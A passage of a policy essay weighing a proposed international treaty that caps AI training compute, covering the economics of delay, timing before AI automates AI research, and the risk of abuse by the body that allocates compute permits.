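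Suppose a cap costs 1 percent of world output each year, and a catastrophe would cost ten years of output. The cap is worthwhile if each year of it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. For someone who believes the chance of extinction is 10 percent, the figure Scher and colleagues start from, a year's delay would need to remove only a hundredth of that risk. Supporters would find it harder to show that delay removes the risk rather than postponing it. If safety research made no progress during the pause, the world would have given up the output and would still face the same danger afterwards.

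Critics can also point to timing. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to take effect before AI could automate much of AI research, and say that controls on training would not be enough after that. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. The longer governments wait, the more they would have to regulate running AI as well as training it, which means closer surveillance of ordinary users.

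Whoever allocates compute would also gain great power. In the draft treaty, a council that initially consists of the United States and China could change the limits, and a government could use the same permits to deny its opponents computing power. Companies that received free permits would profit from the scarcity and have a reason to keep newcomers out.

Scher and colleagues answer that having no treaty would be worse, because control of superintelligence could fall to between one and ten people at a private company, with little public oversight. This is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it does little to persuade those who think it is far away, because they see the new authority as a certain drawback and the dictatorship it would prevent as speculative.

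Governments can reduce the danger by limiting the discretion of whoever runs the system. They could auction permits instead of awarding them, publish every allocation, let courts review refusals and make the authority expire unless legislatures renew it. Auctions would favor the richest companies, so a government might reserve some compute for universities and poorer countries. O'Neill and colleagues prefer to spread authority among many institutions. That would make abuse harder, but a cap on the world total still needs a single set of accounts that all the institutions accept.
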